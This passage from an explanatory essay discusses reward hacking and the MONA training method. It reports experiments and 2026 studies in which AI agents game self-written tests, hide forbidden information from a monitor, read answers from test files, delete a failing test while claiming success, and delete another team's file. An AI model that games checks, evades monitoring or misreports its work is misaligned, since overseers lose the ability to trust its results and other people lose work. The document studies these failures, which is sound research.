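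Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes two AI-generated papers in which OpenAI put the exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4. The first, in October, gave a method that lowered the exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4. Several mathematicians soon reproduced or extended the result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The second paper, in November, gave a proof that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the value 9/4 in Lean. By that paper's bound, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

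A rater who was sure that the exponent was 2 might have given low approval to any step towards proving a higher value. The proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so outcome reward could have kept a program working on the proof. But this is a weaker case of misjudgment than move 37, because the experts had only guessed at the answer and nobody had asked them to score steps in the proof. Someone who expected 2 could still have recognised a good idea for proving 9/4.

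People also still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. Maier notes that the version OpenAI formalised in Lean leaves out division, whereas the written theorem allows it. The difference hardly matters here, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, methods without division can reach the same exponent. But a program rewarded for proving formal statements might find one that is much easier to prove than its author intended. Proofs that no computer has checked are less like Go. In October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts containing such proofs because of a sign error.

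### A program that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues built their coding experiment around a flawed measure of results. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, short programming problems, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides. The model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct answer. It then wrote code to solve the problem, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the code passed.

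A separate copy of Gemini graded the tests. A test got one point if its input was valid and its answer correct, and 0.3 if only one of these was true. The grader's instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the model could write ten tests with equal-sided triangles, then submit code that always answers "true". Each problem also came with 10 to 20 reliable tests, which the researchers used to measure how good the code really was.

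The average grade for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the grader gives easy tests 0.9 and thorough ones 1.0. The code passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. The two methods would then credit the test-writing step like this:

| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the tests, counted at a tenth | 0.09 | 0.10 |
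| Score for the code | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Credit under ordinary training | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Credit under MONA | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training therefore favours easy tests, while MONA slightly favours thorough ones.

The experiment showed the same pattern. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same grades and scores. Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but worse code according to the reliable tests. Models under both methods tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

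In this task, approval from a mediocre grader led to better work than outcome reward, the opposite of what one would expect in Go. But the researchers designed the task with a flaw that a program could exploit in two steps. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, so that training had room to improve it. Lindner acknowledges that they chose situations in which MONA helps.

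Filan also pointed out that if the grader had scored only correctness, easy and thorough tests would have scored the same, and MONA would not have favoured thorough ones. Lindner thinks the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher without being told to, as a person might. The team did not try a grader that scored only correctness. MONA can therefore work with an imperfect rater, but it seems to need one that rates honest work at least slightly higher.

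MONA also doesn't stop tricks that take only one step. Some models wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code, but it still happened sometimes, more often under ordinary training than under MONA. Lindner argues that people can catch such tricks more easily because a single step gives the model fewer ways to deceive them.

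In a second experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to hide forbidden information from a monitor and use it later, while MONA did not.

### Can raters learn from results?

Go professionals came to approve of the early 3-3 invasion after seeing engines win with it. A designer might train raters for other work similarly, by showing them how earlier projects turned out. The raters could then recognise more good steps, but they might also learn to approve of whatever raises the measured score.

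In the example of easy and thorough tests, suppose a rater's own judgment gives easy tests 0.5 and thorough ones 0.8. He then sees that many past projects with easy tests had an average measured score of 1.0, while those with thorough tests averaged 0.7. If he gives those results more than half the weight in his approval, he will prefer easy tests. His approval then rewards the program for easy tests, even though it never receives the later reward directly. Giving results that much weight would have done no harm in Go, because the wins were real.

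Farquhar and colleagues tested a more direct version of this. After each step, they let a frozen copy of a model, which did not change during training, finish the task, and they used the result as the approval for that step. Reward hacking returned even though the program gained nothing from its own later behaviour, because it quickly learned to take steps that led the frozen model to a high score in the forbidden way.

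The results in that experiment came from the same steps that were being evaluated. A rater who learned from other people's projects years ago gives the program much less to exploit, because the program can't change those results. The danger grows if raters keep revising their views based on the program's own successes, since each round of training can then teach them to like the tricks from the last round. To limit this, a designer could teach raters only from independently checked results and hide the current program's scores from them.

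Other arrangements fall in between. If the rater finishes the task himself and scores the step by his own result, he won't reward a trick he would never complete. But the program may learn to nudge him into completing one without his noticing. If the program finishes the task in a simulator, it can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out, such as a real bank's software. Farquhar and colleagues think this offers some protection but gives up most of MONA's.

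There are also good reasons to let raters see consequences. Language models trained on people's ratings often flatter users or agree with their mistakes. A rater may like such an answer at first, but not after seeing what happens when the user relies on it. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they score the answer. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this may help with flattery, which takes only one step. They would rather fix it in other ways, because feedback based on outcomes can bring back tricks that take several steps.

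How a rater learns of a plan's consequences also matters. Lindner points out that a prediction can make a rater more suspicious. Filan's imaginary rater might have rejected the plan if a simulator had shown him that he would take the chemical and then approve of it. He would have been in no state to judge the plan if he had scored it only after taking the chemical.

### Steps and results in language models

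Language models that solve mathematics problems write out their reasoning, so people can score either each step or the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared these two kinds of feedback on school-level problems. They led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models that learned only from final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which checking the answer can't detect.

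Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained one model to score steps and another to predict whether a whole solution reached the right answer, then used each to choose the best of many solutions. The step scorer chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the other model for 72.4%. This favours judging steps when choosing among finished solutions, but it doesn't show which signal produces a better problem solver.

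The Chinese company DeepSeek changed many people's expectations when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, almost entirely on whether its final answers were right, with a small reward for the format. On problems from a high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's success rate on the first attempt rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It reported that using a trained model to score the steps also encouraged reward hacking.

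These results fit the comparison with Go. In competition mathematics, a program can check an answer and try again any number of times, so rewarding results works very well. It works less well when people also care whether the reasoning is sound.

None of the three projects tested MONA. Raters in the earlier studies mostly judged whether a step was correct, and a correct step may not help solve the problem. Lindner says that some people once used "process supervision" for nearly the same idea as MONA, but the term now usually means scoring each step and still training the program on the sum of the scores. Farquhar and colleagues' coding model also received step scores, and it still learned to cheat under ordinary training.

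For longer tasks, Lindner imagines letting an agent work for an hour, instead of a day, before a rater judges whether its approach is good. He would make each step as long as possible without giving the agent time to do something catastrophic or irreversible. He doesn't expect this to work as well as outcome reward could with a correct measure, but he thinks it could be good enough to automate AI safety research.

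### How often agents cheat in 2026

There would be little reason to accept weaker performance in exchange for MONA's protection if agents rarely exploited flawed measures. Several results from 2026 show how often they do.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions online, and others read the answers from the test's own files. If a developer had rewarded every pass, about 37% of the rewards would have gone to cheating.

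With the strictest instructions not to cheat, the models' rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own systems. Earlier audits had found far less cheating on such exercises, one in 0.3% of the logs and another in 3.4% of the successful attempts. The audits covered different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that developers can easily underestimate how much their measures reward cheating.

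Other tests found the same behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had already rejected.

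Such tests may exaggerate the problem by making cheating unusually easy. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one case, an agent couldn't convert a failing test, so it deleted the test and reported that the conversion was complete. A reward based on the remaining tests would have counted this as a success.

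Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on everyday tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below include figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

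| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

AI developers commonly train their models by rewarding results, so outcome reward alone probably doesn't explain why one model cheats almost 80 times as often as another. Some models' low rates suggest that developers can remove most of the cheating they recognise without giving up outcome reward. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' advice to rely on monitoring for current systems. High rates are worrying beyond the lost work, because InternetUA also reports an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

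Gray Swan can only count the cheating that its researchers recognise. Deleting another team's file is easy to recognise as cheating once somebody looks. But if a task had no reliable final score and an agent found a strategy that looked as strange to experts as move 37 first did, the researchers might not know whether it was cheating or a discovery.
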